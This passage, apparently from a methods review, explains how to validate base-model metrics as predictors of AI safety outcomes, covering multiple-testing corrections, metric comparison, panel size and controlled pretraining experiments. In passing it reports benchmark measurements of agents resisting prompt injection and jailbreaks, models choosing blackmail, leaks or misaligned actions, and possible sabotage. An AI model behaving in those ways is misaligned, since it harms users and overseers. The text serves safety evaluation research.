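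Researchers can often choose a scoring rule on its merits, before looking at any outcome. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labelled every record unsafe would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored had a lower F1, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini, which recognised 97% of the safe records, scored only 0.702. This is a good reason to reject F1 as the main score, regardless of what it correlates with.

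Even the method of adjustment can change which metric looks better. InjecAgent measures whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the data that its tools return. On the same 18 models, its adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was 0.47, compared with 0.41 for R-Judge specificity. When Wang and colleagues switched from the Spearman to the Pearson correlation of the residuals, InjecAgent fell to 0.41 and R-Judge specificity rose to 0.49.

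### Correcting for the number of tests

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The simplest way to keep it below 5% is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 20 metrics, each p-value must be below 0.0025, which for twelve models means a correlation of about 0.81. *Holm's method* gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

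The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the metrics that pass. Benjamini and Hochberg's method controls it by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing the one at rank k with 0.05 × k/20. The researcher finds the highest rank that meets its limit and accepts every metric up to that rank. Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented search over 20 metrics:

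| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

If the other 15 p-values are all large, one metric passes under Bonferroni and Holm, and three pass under Benjamini–Hochberg. A team that wants a shortlist for further testing can tolerate an occasional false positive and should control the false discovery rate. A company that plans to rely on a single metric for release decisions has more reason to control the family-wise error rate.

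Correcting for multiple metrics greatly reduces statistical power in a small panel. With twelve models, a metric with a true correlation of 0.7 has about a 70% chance of passing an ordinary significance test, but about a 25% chance after a Bonferroni correction for 20 metrics.

A permutation test is less conservative when the metrics are related. The researcher shuffles the outcome among the models, recalculates all 20 correlations and records the largest, then repeats this several thousand times. The best real metric passes if its correlation exceeds 95% of those maxima. Shuffling the outcome preserves the relationships between the metrics, so near-duplicates barely raise the threshold. If the metrics correlate at 0.73 with each other, the threshold for twelve models drops from 0.81 to roughly 0.75. The same procedure can cover every combination of prompt, layer and outcome that the team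 tried, if it kept a record of them.

García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, argues that separate tests need no correction when each supports its own claim. That is reasonable for a paper that reports all 20 metrics and draws a conclusion about each. The argument does not apply to a paper claiming that safety can be predicted from base models, because a false positive from any of the 20 metrics would have supported that claim.

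Correcting the p-value still leaves the selected metric's correlation too high. If 20 metrics all had a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and were otherwise unrelated, the best of them would typically show a correlation of about 0.8 across twelve models. The only reliable way to estimate the selected metric's true correlation is to measure it on models that weren't used to select it. Splitting the twelve models in half would leave six for this test, and with six models only a correlation of 0.886 or more is significant, so the team would need new models.

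### Comparing two metrics on the same models

Suppose metric A has a correlation of 0.62 with the outcome in a panel of twelve models (p ≈ 0.03), and metric B has a correlation of 0.52 (p ≈ 0.09). The gap between the correlations could easily be chance, even though only A's passes the arbitrary 0.05 threshold for significance. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, describe it as a common fallacy to conclude from such a difference in significance that A is the better predictor.

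Choosing between A and B takes a test of the difference. Both correlations use the same models and the same outcome, so their errors are related, and a test for two separate samples would be wrong. *Williams's test* takes this into account. If r₁ and r₂ are the two metrics' correlations with the outcome, r₁₂ is their correlation with each other and r̄ is the average of r₁ and r₂, then

t = (r₁ − r₂) √[ (n − 3)(1 + r₁₂) / (2R + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³(n − 3)/(n − 1)) ]

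where R = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂. The researcher looks up the result in the t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom.

If A and B correlate at 0.73, R is 0.283 and t is 0.52. The p-value is about 0.6, so the panel provides practically no evidence that A is better than B. With the same average correlation, a significant gap would have to be about 0.35, such as 0.75 against 0.40. *Steiger's test*, which applies the Fisher transformation to both correlations before comparing them, gives almost the same result here (z = 0.52).

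García‐Pérez simulated ten tests for a difference between two correlations and recommended five, with Williams's first and Steiger's among the others. His smallest samples had 20 observations. When the data were not normal, the tests sometimes gave far too many false positives. He also reanalysed published studies, including one in which grades in a programming course were significantly correlated with the ratio of two finger lengths on the right hand (−0.22) but not on the left (−0.13). The difference between the two correlations was not significant by Williams's test (p = 0.46).

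The significance of a gap between two metrics depends heavily on how strongly they correlate with each other. Papers should report this correlation, but García‐Pérez notes that they rarely do. In Li and colleagues' study of RuDE on 16 base models, RuDE had a correlation of 0.67 with the outcome on HealthBench, and perplexity had a correlation of only 0.04. Williams's test gives p ≈ 0.06 for that gap if RuDE and perplexity are uncorrelated, 0.02 if they correlate at 0.3, and less than 0.001 if they correlate at 0.6. Closely related metrics share most of their chance errors, so a gap between them is harder to explain as chance.

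A *paired bootstrap* can replace the formula. It calculates both correlations on each resampled set of models and records the difference. It also works for rank and partial correlations but, like other bootstraps, has trouble with repeated models in small panels.

Williams's test and the paired bootstrap can both miss obvious differences between metrics. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) studied automatic scores for summaries, which researchers validate by correlating them with human ratings. They compared a standard score, ROUGE-1, with a worse version calculated from only a random part of each summary. Across 16 summarisation systems, the two methods almost never detected that the full version was better, even when the worse version used very little of the text.

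Significant differences between metrics were hard to find partly because the correlations with human ratings were low, at about 0.6 for ROUGE-1. In machine translation, where the correlations averaged about 0.9, Williams's test found significant differences between 81 of 231 pairs of metrics. When Deutsch and colleagues shifted those correlations down to an average of 0.6, only three pairs still differed significantly.

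They recommend a permutation test that randomly swaps the two metrics' scores for individual summaries, which had the most power in their simulation. 

For a claim about how safety metrics perform on new models, it is better to swap all of a model's scores between the metrics at once, which allows 4,096 combinations with twelve models. Individual test items would be the wrong unit, because swapping them separately makes each model's averages on the two shuffled metrics nearly equal. The shuffled differences are then tiny, so almost any consistent difference between the real metrics looks significant, even one that depends on these particular models.

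The data often don't show which metric is best. A yearly competition for machine translation metrics uses Williams's test and names as winners all those that no other metric significantly beats. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that nine metrics shared first place for Chinese-to-English in 2017. Safety researchers with a dozen models will probably see similar ties, and can reasonably choose the tied metric that is cheapest to run.

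### How the choice of models changes agreement

Researchers can choose the panel of models as freely as the metric. *Benchmark Meta2 Evaluation* (2024), the paper that introduced the BenchBench software, examined the practice of validating a new benchmark by correlating it with an established one, using results from more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models. Kendall's tau between Chatbot Arena, a ranking by human votes, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models included. With small random subsets of models, the standard deviation of tau approached 0.25.

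Agreement was also lower among models that ranked next to each other than across the whole range. It was a little under 0.5 in the bottom tier, below 0.2 in the middle and around 0.3 at the top. A researcher can therefore raise a correlation by adding a few very weak models, and may do so unintentionally, since small old models are the cheapest to run.

The paper recommends using at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range, and reporting results separately for groups of similar models. Choosing models this way reduced the standard deviation of the correlations from 0.31 to 0.20. Adding two other recommendations, averaging several reference benchmarks and basing the threshold on how well existing benchmarks agree, reduced it to 0.10. Random selection prevents researchers from picking the models themselves, but models from the same family are still not independent.

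### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Wang and colleagues' *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports what happened to several correlations as its panel of models grew. All its models are post-trained, and it compares different behaviours of the same finished models, so it provides no direct evidence about metrics on base models, but the statistical problems are the same.

The audit tested whether one agent-safety benchmark can stand in for another, using up to 22 models from nine developers. Most of the models had results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and the three benchmarks ranked them very differently. Of the 18 models with results on all three, Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It also had the worst specificity on R-Judge, where it labelled 96% of the safe records unsafe.

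The correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64 across the first seven models but +0.02 across all 18. The first result had suggested a trade-off in which models that refuse more harmful tasks also label more safe behavior as unsafe. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. This is close to what chance would produce, since two unrelated scores for seven independent models reach that level about 27% of the time. The original −0.64 had a p-value of about 0.14, which was already a reason for caution. The 18-model estimate is also uncertain, because leaving out one developer at a time moved it between −0.22 and +0.39.

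The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU fell from 0.85 in nine models to 0.16 in 20. A significance test on the first nine would not have revealed the problem, because the early correlation has a p-value below 0.01. Nine models from a few developers can share a pattern that later models lack.

Wang and colleagues then compared each benchmark with three other outcomes, adjusting for capability each time. The panels had 19 to 21 models.

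| Benchmark | Success on customer-service tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

If all nine true correlations were zero, the largest observed correlation would typically be about 0.42, so the 0.37 is unremarkable. The 0.72 is much harder to attribute to chance. Its p-value was 0.0005, or 0.005 after a Bonferroni correction for nine correlations. Resampling whole developers gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, which excludes zero but is consistent with anything from a weak relationship to a nearly perfect one.

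The adjusted correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test should be interpreted cautiously. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so their scores should correlate, and Wang and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the two measure the same thing rather than as evidence of general safety. The correlation also depended on how the jailbreak outcome was defined. It was 0.50 with a single jailbreak prompt, when half the models refused every request, and 0.72 when the outcome averaged three prompts. Averaging improves the measurement, but it is also another analytic choice. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would have been 0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.90.

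The other eight associations are unresolved. The audit found no sign that these benchmarks predict task success beyond what capability predicts, but it could easily have missed a moderate relationship. With 18 models, a true correlation would have to be about 0.62 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### When the panel grows in response to results

More capable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks, but the correlation weakened from −0.44 in the original 21 models to −0.16 in a panel of 40. The way the panel grew makes it hard to judge whether the problem has faded in newer models.

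Wang and colleagues expanded the panel in two stages in July 2026. They began with eight candidates, mainly to check the link between R-Judge and avoiding blackmail and leaks. The adjusted correlation fell from 0.41 in 18 models to 0.23 in 25. This was below the stopping threshold of 0.30 they had set, so they ran R-Judge on no more models. They had also seen the link with capability weaken. They then chose 17 more candidates and predicted that the correlation with capability across the whole panel would be between −0.20 and +0.25, and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate fell in the predicted range, but the interval ran from −0.54 to 0.22 and so included −0.44.

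| Models | n | Correlation of capability with avoiding blackmail and leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.45 |
| Added in the first stage | 6 | 0.54 |
| Added in the second stage | 13 | 0.01 |
| All added models | 19 | 0.07 |
| Whole panel | 40 | −0.16 |

(The original figure is −0.45 here because Wang and colleagues recalculated the capability scores on the larger panel.)

The whole panel includes the 21 models that prompted the question, so it cannot independently test the correlation found in them. If that correlation was a fluke, those models still pull the new estimate toward it. The prediction was also easier than it seems because the researchers already had results for 27 of the 40 models when they made it.

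Wang and colleagues used a bootstrap that allowed for the overlap, and their interval for the change, −0.25 to +0.78, includes zero. Comparing the original models with only the 19 added ones avoids the overlap. The difference is then larger, with correlations of −0.45 in the original models and 0.07 in the added ones, but a test using the Fisher transformation still gives a p-value of about 0.12. The second-stage models offer the cleanest test, but there are only 13 of them.

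The researchers acknowledge most of this. They describe all their analyses as exploratory and do not claim to control the family-wise error rate. Adding models also weakened their earlier findings, which is the opposite of what happens when a team adds models until a result becomes significant.

Adding models until a result becomes significant, called *optional stopping*, raises the false positive rate even if every model is a fair addition. A team that tests an uninformative metric after 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 independent models, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, will report a significant result about 14% of the time. The team can keep the overall rate at 5% by fixing the number of models in advance and testing only once, or by requiring p below about 0.016 at each of the five tests.

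### What preregistration fixes

*Preregistration* means depositing a dated plan with an independent registry before seeing the results. For a safety metric, the plan should specify the exact prompts, layer and scoring rule, the outcome, which correlation coefficient to use, and any control variables. It should also list the models or give a rule for including them, and specify how to handle a model that produces unusable answers. Gringras, for example, excluded GPT-5.2 as his registered plan required, so readers need not wonder whether he dropped it because of its effect on the correlation.

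Wang and colleagues wrote down hypotheses and rules before each stage, but they do not call the work preregistered because nobody outside the team recorded when they did so. An independent timestamp would have taken almost no effort, though it would not have made the second stage a fresh test of the first.

Registering a metric in advance is also less convincing for released models, because their outcomes may be public before anyone proposes the metric. A researcher who knows which instruct models are easy to jailbreak can register a metric that happens to rank the corresponding base models correctly. The plan is more convincing if it covers models that developers have not yet released, or an outcome that nobody has measured. Registration also does not remove confounding, because a metric that only tracks parameter count will pass a registered test as easily as an unregistered one.

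Researchers still need to explore, since nobody knows in advance which layer or prompt will work. The plan only has to keep exploration separate from the test. With Chang and colleagues' 75 base models, a researcher could try any number of metrics on the 36 models from 12 of the data mixtures, register the best one, and test it once on the 39 models from the other 13. Keeping all three training runs of a mixture on the same side of the split would prevent the metric from succeeding just because it was chosen using models trained on the same data.

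## Experiments that vary pretraining while holding size fixed

Unlike a panel of released models, Chang and colleagues' 75 base models all share the same architecture, number of parameters and amount of pretraining text. A single research group pretrained them, varying only the data mixture and the random seed. Researchers with such a panel can give every model the same post-training and correlate the metric with the outcome as before. Size and compute cannot produce the correlation, because they do not vary.

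The 75 models are among 1,050 that Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained for *DataDecide*, using 25 data mixtures at each of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. The mixtures include well-known collections of web text and versions of them with the code removed or with stricter quality filters. Even this panel has fewer than 25 fully independent mixtures, because some are closely related. For example, five are versions of a collection called Dolma 1.7, and three more blend it with another collection.

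### Fifty variants of one small model

The closest existing test of base-model metrics at a fixed size measures ability rather than safety. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) continued training a one-billion-parameter model in 50 different ways, for 100 billion tokens each. Thirty-five of the variants kept the data the same and combined seven training objectives with five learning rates, which control how far each update moves the model's parameters. The objectives included ordinary next-token prediction and span corruption, which removes short stretches of text and trains the model to fill them in. Ten other variants changed the mix of sources, such as web pages, code and books. The remaining five selected documents by length, labelled their source or did both.

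Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task: commonsense reasoning, answering questions using retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of the 50 variants, they checked whether a score measured before fine-tuning correctly predicted which variant did better afterwards.

| Score before fine-tuning | Commonsense | With documents | From memory |
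|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on span corruption | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Answering with documents, after five examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Perplexity was right less than half of the time on all three tasks, which is worse than guessing. A classifier that combined five scores was right 73% to 75% of the time on variants it had not been trained on.

Zeng and colleagues emphasise that their scores had less than half the error rate of perplexity. For commonsense reasoning, averaged over repeated splits of the variants, the error rate was 69.4% for perplexity, 31.3% for the document-based score and 24.7% for the classifier. But an error rate above 50% is easy to halve, since choosing the variant with the *worse* perplexity would have given an error rate of 30.6%. That is slightly better than the document-based score, although nobody would have known in advance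 to choose that way.

The published scores suggest why lower perplexity went with worse fine-tuned performance. For all seven objectives, the variant with the highest learning rate had worse perplexity than the one with the lowest, but did better on commonsense reasoning after fine-tuning. The learning rate is therefore a confounder. The objective is another, since models trained only to fill gaps predicted the next token poorly but did well after fine-tuning. Holding model size fixed removes confounding by size, but not by other variables.

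A team choosing between data filters would normally keep the objective and learning rate the same. Only six of the variants trained on next-token prediction differ solely in their mix of sources, and perplexity ordered 5 of their 15 pairs correctly for commonsense reasoning. That is no better than guessing, but with only six models it isn't evidence that perplexity ranks them backwards (p ≈ 0.47). The study therefore shows that perplexity is misleading when objectives and learning rates vary, but provides much less evidence about how it performs when only the data varies.

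Perplexity predicts results after fine-tuning much better when models differ in size. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked base models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters by perplexity and compared the rankings with results after fine-tuning. The average Kendall's τ was 0.78, meaning about 89% of pairs were in the right order. The tasks and training objectives differ from those of Zeng and colleagues, so the two studies are not directly comparable, but they still suggest that a score can predict well across sizes and badly at a single size.

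Even the better scores were unreliable for pairs of variants that differed little after fine-tuning. The classifier was near chance for the fifth of pairs that differed least and right about 90% of the time for the fifth that differed most. To be sure of including the best variant, a team would have had to fine-tune the classifier's top seven or eight.

The 1,225 pairs also provide much less evidence than 1,225 independent pairs would, because each variant appears in 49 of them. Treating the pairs as independent gives a confidence interval of 74% to 79% for the 77% in the table. Bonett and Wright's formula for Kendall's τ, applied with the 50 variants as the units, gives 69% to 83%. This interval is still too narrow, because many variants differ only in learning rate and so are not independent either. Two pairs of variants have identical published values on all five scores, so the panel may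 contain only 48 different models.

### Four variants that read different things about AI

Tice and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining* is the clearest example of a controlled experiment on how a model is disposed to behave. Its four main model variants each have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on about 550 billion tokens. The *unfiltered* variant was trained on ordinary web text. For the *filtered* variant, the researchers removed documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, to the unfiltered text. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly for one variant and well for the other.

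| Variant | Misaligned choices, questions from articles | Misaligned choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These are the scores of the base models. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, so the fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions shows that the effect extended beyond the scenarios in the documents. All four variants then received the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When a system prompt asked the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered variant chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the variant trained with documents about well-behaved AI.

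As in a randomised trial, the experimenters decided which model got which data, so the gap can't be due to differences in developers' care or post-training skill, as it might be among released models. But Tice and colleagues trained only one model per variant, and their error bars cover different prompt formats, not different seeds. Chang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much seeds matter. In their jailbreak tests, a single model's compliance rate was typically 3.4 percentage points from the long-run average for its data mixture, so two single models could easily differ by 5 points by chance. If the variation was similar here, the gaps of 36 points before post-training and 25 points after it are far too large to be due to chance, but the 6-point gap between the unfiltered variant and the one with documents about misbehaving AI could be.

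Four variants can therefore support a causal claim about data if the gap between two of them is much larger than the variation between runs. But the correlation between metric and outcome describes how well the metric ranks data mixtures in general, so its sample size is only 4. Two of the variants swapped places after post-training, so ρ is at most 0.8, and even a perfect ranking of four models would not be statistically significant.

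The variants are also extreme. The researchers wrote millions of documents to shift the behaviour they measured, which gave the base models scores ranging from 9% to 51%. Ordinary data filters would produce much more similar models, and a metric that can distinguish models scoring 9% and 51% may not distinguish models scoring 40% and 43%.

### Checkpoints and seeds

Because pretraining is expensive, researchers may enlarge a panel by taking several checkpoints from each run. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) shows how this affects a correlation, although its checkpoints come from supervised fine-tuning and its outcome is programming ability. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on programming problems with three seeds and saved five checkpoints per seed, between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data, for 15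 observations. Each checkpoint then went through the same reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight answers to each problem and learned from the ones that passed the tests.

One predictor was entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Another was pass@1, the model's success rate with a single attempt. The outcome was the best pass@10 during reinforcement learning, the chance of solving a problem within ten attempts. These are averages over the three seeds:

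| Passes through the data | Entropy | pass@1 | Best pass@10 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

Across the 15 observations, the outcome had a rank correlation of 0.63 with entropy and −0.74 with pass@1. Aphale and Liu also subtracted each seed's average from its five values and report the resulting *seed-demeaned* correlations, 0.69 and −0.75. Demeaning removes any advantage that one seed has at every checkpoint, but the three seeds at each checkpoint are still close to repeats of one another, which is the larger problem. Demeaning also uses up degrees of freedom. Aphale and Liu count correlations stronger than 0.521 as significant, which is the threshold for 15 independent observations, but after subtracting three averages the threshold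 should be about 0.55. One of the correlations they report as significant, −0.54, is weaker than that.

Across the five averages, entropy correlates with the outcome at 0.70 (p = 0.23) and pass@1 at −0.90 (p = 0.08). The number of passes through the data predicts the outcome perfectly, so anything that rises or falls steadily during fine-tuning would look like an excellent predictor, even if it had no effect on the outcome. Checkpoints from a pretraining run would have the same problem, because almost everything changes with the number of tokens.

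The sample size for a claim about base models in general is only two, and the results from the two models disagree. Aphale and Liu repeated the experiment with four checkpoints of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and the correlation between entropy and the outcome, calculated from the averages, was −0.80. The four outcomes lie between 0.861 and 0.891, so this correlation is probably noise, but it does not confirm the result from Qwen.

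Aphale and Liu offer an explanation for the difference that does not depend on the correlations. The model learns nothing from a problem if all eight answers pass or all eight fail. When the success rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)⁸ + p⁸, which exceeds one half once p drops below 8.3%. During reinforcement learning, the most heavily fine-tuned Qwen checkpoint fell to a 2% success rate, at which it learns nothing from 85% of problems. The DeepSeek checkpoints all started above 35%. This explanation yields a prediction that other researchers can test on new base models, which is more useful than data from another ten checkpoints of the same two.

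Extra pretraining seeds are more useful than extra checkpoints, but they do not increase the number of data mixtures. Chang and colleagues found that comparing two mixtures using one model from each ranked them incorrectly 23.4% of the time, relative to the ranking based on the average of all six models per mixture. More seeds reduce this error. Three pretraining runs with one post-training run each raise the reliability of a mixture's score from 0.49 to 0.74. Two post-training runs of the same base model raise it only to 0.54, and extra prompts do not reduce the variation between runs.

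Whether seeds count toward the sample size depends on the question. Chang and colleagues' panel has 25 units for a team comparing data mixtures, and between 25 and 75 for a team choosing among existing base models.

### One post-training recipe for every model

Zhang and colleagues studied perplexity as part of a larger test of what happens when every model gets the same preparation. They used 61 base and instruct models from six families, and 24 benchmarks with their own training data. They tested the models as released, then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training data, using the same procedure throughout, and tested the resulting 1,464 models.

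Before fine-tuning, the average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.52. After every model received the same fine-tuning, it was 0.76, and agreement had improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before the fine-tuning and 88% after it. Much of the earlier disagreement arose because developers prepare their models for some tests more than others. Safety scores for a panel of released instruct models have the same weakness, because they partly reflect how closely each developer's refusal training resembled the test.

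Zhang and colleagues also give a reason to keep size fixed. A single component accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% afterward, and models with more pretraining compute scored higher on that component. Preparing the models equally removed the differences between developers' recipes and left scale as the dominant influence. Using a common recipe for models of many sizes could therefore make confounding by scale worse.

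The result for one recipe may not hold for another. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, the effect of size changed direction between settings. The researchers also tried a diagnostic that did not require training, which measured how much less probability a model assigned to harmful answers than to safe ones. Its correlation with model size was between 0 and 0.13 in all three settings, and they concluded that no diagnostic they had tried could replace running the training. The correlation with size is only indirect evidence for that conclusion, since a score can be unrelated to size and still predict behaviour. In the setting where size and harm correlated at −0.84, the diagnostic's correlation with harm could have been anywhere from −0.62 to 0.46.

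Post-training every variant with two quite different recipes is a reasonable precaution. Chang and colleagues did a limited version of this, replacing the safety examples in their recipe with the same number from other public datasets. Models from the same pretraining run still failed on much the same jailbreaks, while models from different runs failed on different ones, and this pattern was almost exactly as strong as before. The check covered only three base models and one data mixture.

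### How many variants?

The Fisher transformation gives the number of models a study needs. To tell a true correlation ρ₁ from a smaller value ρ₀ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level,

n = 3 + (1 + ρ₁²/2) × ((1.96 + 0.84)/(z₁ − z₀))²

where z₁ and z₀ are the transformed correlations. For a true correlation of 0.6, z₁ is 0.693. Telling it from zero takes 3 + 1.18 × (2.80/0.693)², or 23 models after rounding up. Telling it from 0.3, which a team might consider too weak to be useful, takes 66, because z₀ is then 0.310 and the gap on the transformed scale is only 0.384.

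If the variants come in families, the design effect increases these numbers. The table assumes families of four, with the metric and the outcome having the same ICC:

| True ρ = 0.6, to be told from | Independent models | Families of four, ICCs of 0.3 | Families of four, ICCs of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 29 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 66 | 84 | 138 |

Noise further increases the number of mixtures needed. Suppose the correlation across data mixtures would be 0.6 without noise, and the outcome is as variable as in Chang and colleagues' study. With one model per mixture, the expected correlation falls to 0.42, and distinguishing it from zero takes 46 mixtures. With three pretraining runs per mixture, it falls only to 0.52, and 31 mixtures are enough, but they require 93 runs. If every run costs the same, a team should spend its money on new mixtures and repeat only a few of them to measure how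 much runs vary. These figures assume a metric without noise, so a real study would need somewhat more mixtures and runs.

### Can small models stand in for large ones?

Training 46 variants at the size that Tice and colleagues used is out of reach, because each run takes 20,000 hours on H100 chips and the full set would take 920,000. By the usual formula for training compute, one of their runs took about 38 times as much compute as a one-billion-parameter run in *DataDecide*. With the compute used for their four variants, a team could train about 150 models of that smaller size.

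The small models are useful only if larger ones behave similarly. Magnusson and colleagues tested this for ability. They ranked the 25 data mixtures using models with 150 million parameters, and about 80% of pairs were in the same order as at one billion parameters. The smaller models took roughly 2% of the compute. The agreement varied widely by benchmark. Some benchmarks were predictable from tiny models, but BoolQ was barely predictable until the models were nearly as large as the target. At small sizes, the probability a model gave to the correct answer was often a better predictor than the number of correct answers. A safety metric for small base models could similarly use the probability of a harmful continuation instead of counting how often one appears.

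To show that a *safety metric* validated on small models will work on large ones, researchers need to calculate the correlation between metric and outcome separately at several sizes and check whether it holds steady. An agreement of 80% on ability does not establish this. *DataDecide* has base models for such a test, but the largest are still tiny by current standards and cannot produce some outcomes. A one-billion-parameter model can refuse or comply with a request, but it cannot carry out a long task as an agent and quietly sabotage it. Tice and colleagues say that even their 6.9-billion-parameter models lack the abilities needed for realistic tests of that kind, so they used short scenarios with two options. Small variants are best suited to metrics for refusals, toxicity and similar behaviour.

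Another way to save compute is to start from an existing base model and change only the end of its training. When Tice and colleagues added their documents about well-behaved AI only in the last billion tokens, about 0.2% of the total, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added documents throughout training. Variants made this way come from the same base model, so they should count as one family. A panel should also not mix early and late changes, because adding the documents late affected the base models' scores more than adding them throughout, and this pattern was much less clear after post-training.

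### Several families, with one held out

Variants of one base model can show that a metric works for that model. To learn whether it works more widely, a team could take base models of similar size from six developers, continue pretraining each on several data mixtures, and give every variant the same post-training. The team would develop the metric on five of these families, with eight variants in each, and test it on the sixth.

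The five families can be used to estimate the correlation overall or within families, and the within-family estimate is much more precise. With ICCs of 0.6, the 40 variants carry as much information about the overall correlation as about 11 independent models, so the interval around an observed correlation of 0.6 would run from −0.04 to 0.89. Within families, where shared influences cancel out, the interval around the same correlation runs from 0.31 to 0.79 if the relationship is the same in each family. The within-family estimate is also the one a developer needs when comparing data filters for its own model.

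That calculation requires the families to use mostly different data mixtures. If all five families used the same eight, a mixture that happened to raise both scores would do so five times, and the panel would contain little more than eight independent changes to the data. Two shared mixtures, such as unfiltered text and text passed through one standard filter, would be enough to show whether a change has the same effect on different parents.

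The team should choose the prompts, scoring rule and layer using the first five families, and register those choices before scoring the sixth. The held-out family should come from a developer whose data and tokenizer differ from the others', and it needs more variants than the rest. With eight variants, a metric whose true correlation is 0.6 would pass a one-sided test only about 44% of the time, and reaching 80% takes about 19. At one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens each, all 59 variants together would need about 1.5 times the pretraining compute of one of Tice and colleagues' runs.

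Even a clear success in the sixth family is only one success with a new developer's model. Rotating the held-out family would give six results, but the team would have to choose the metric again each time using only the other five families, and the results would not be independent. If the metric fails in the sixth family, the team can still use it on the parents where it worked and can investigate a specific difference between developers.
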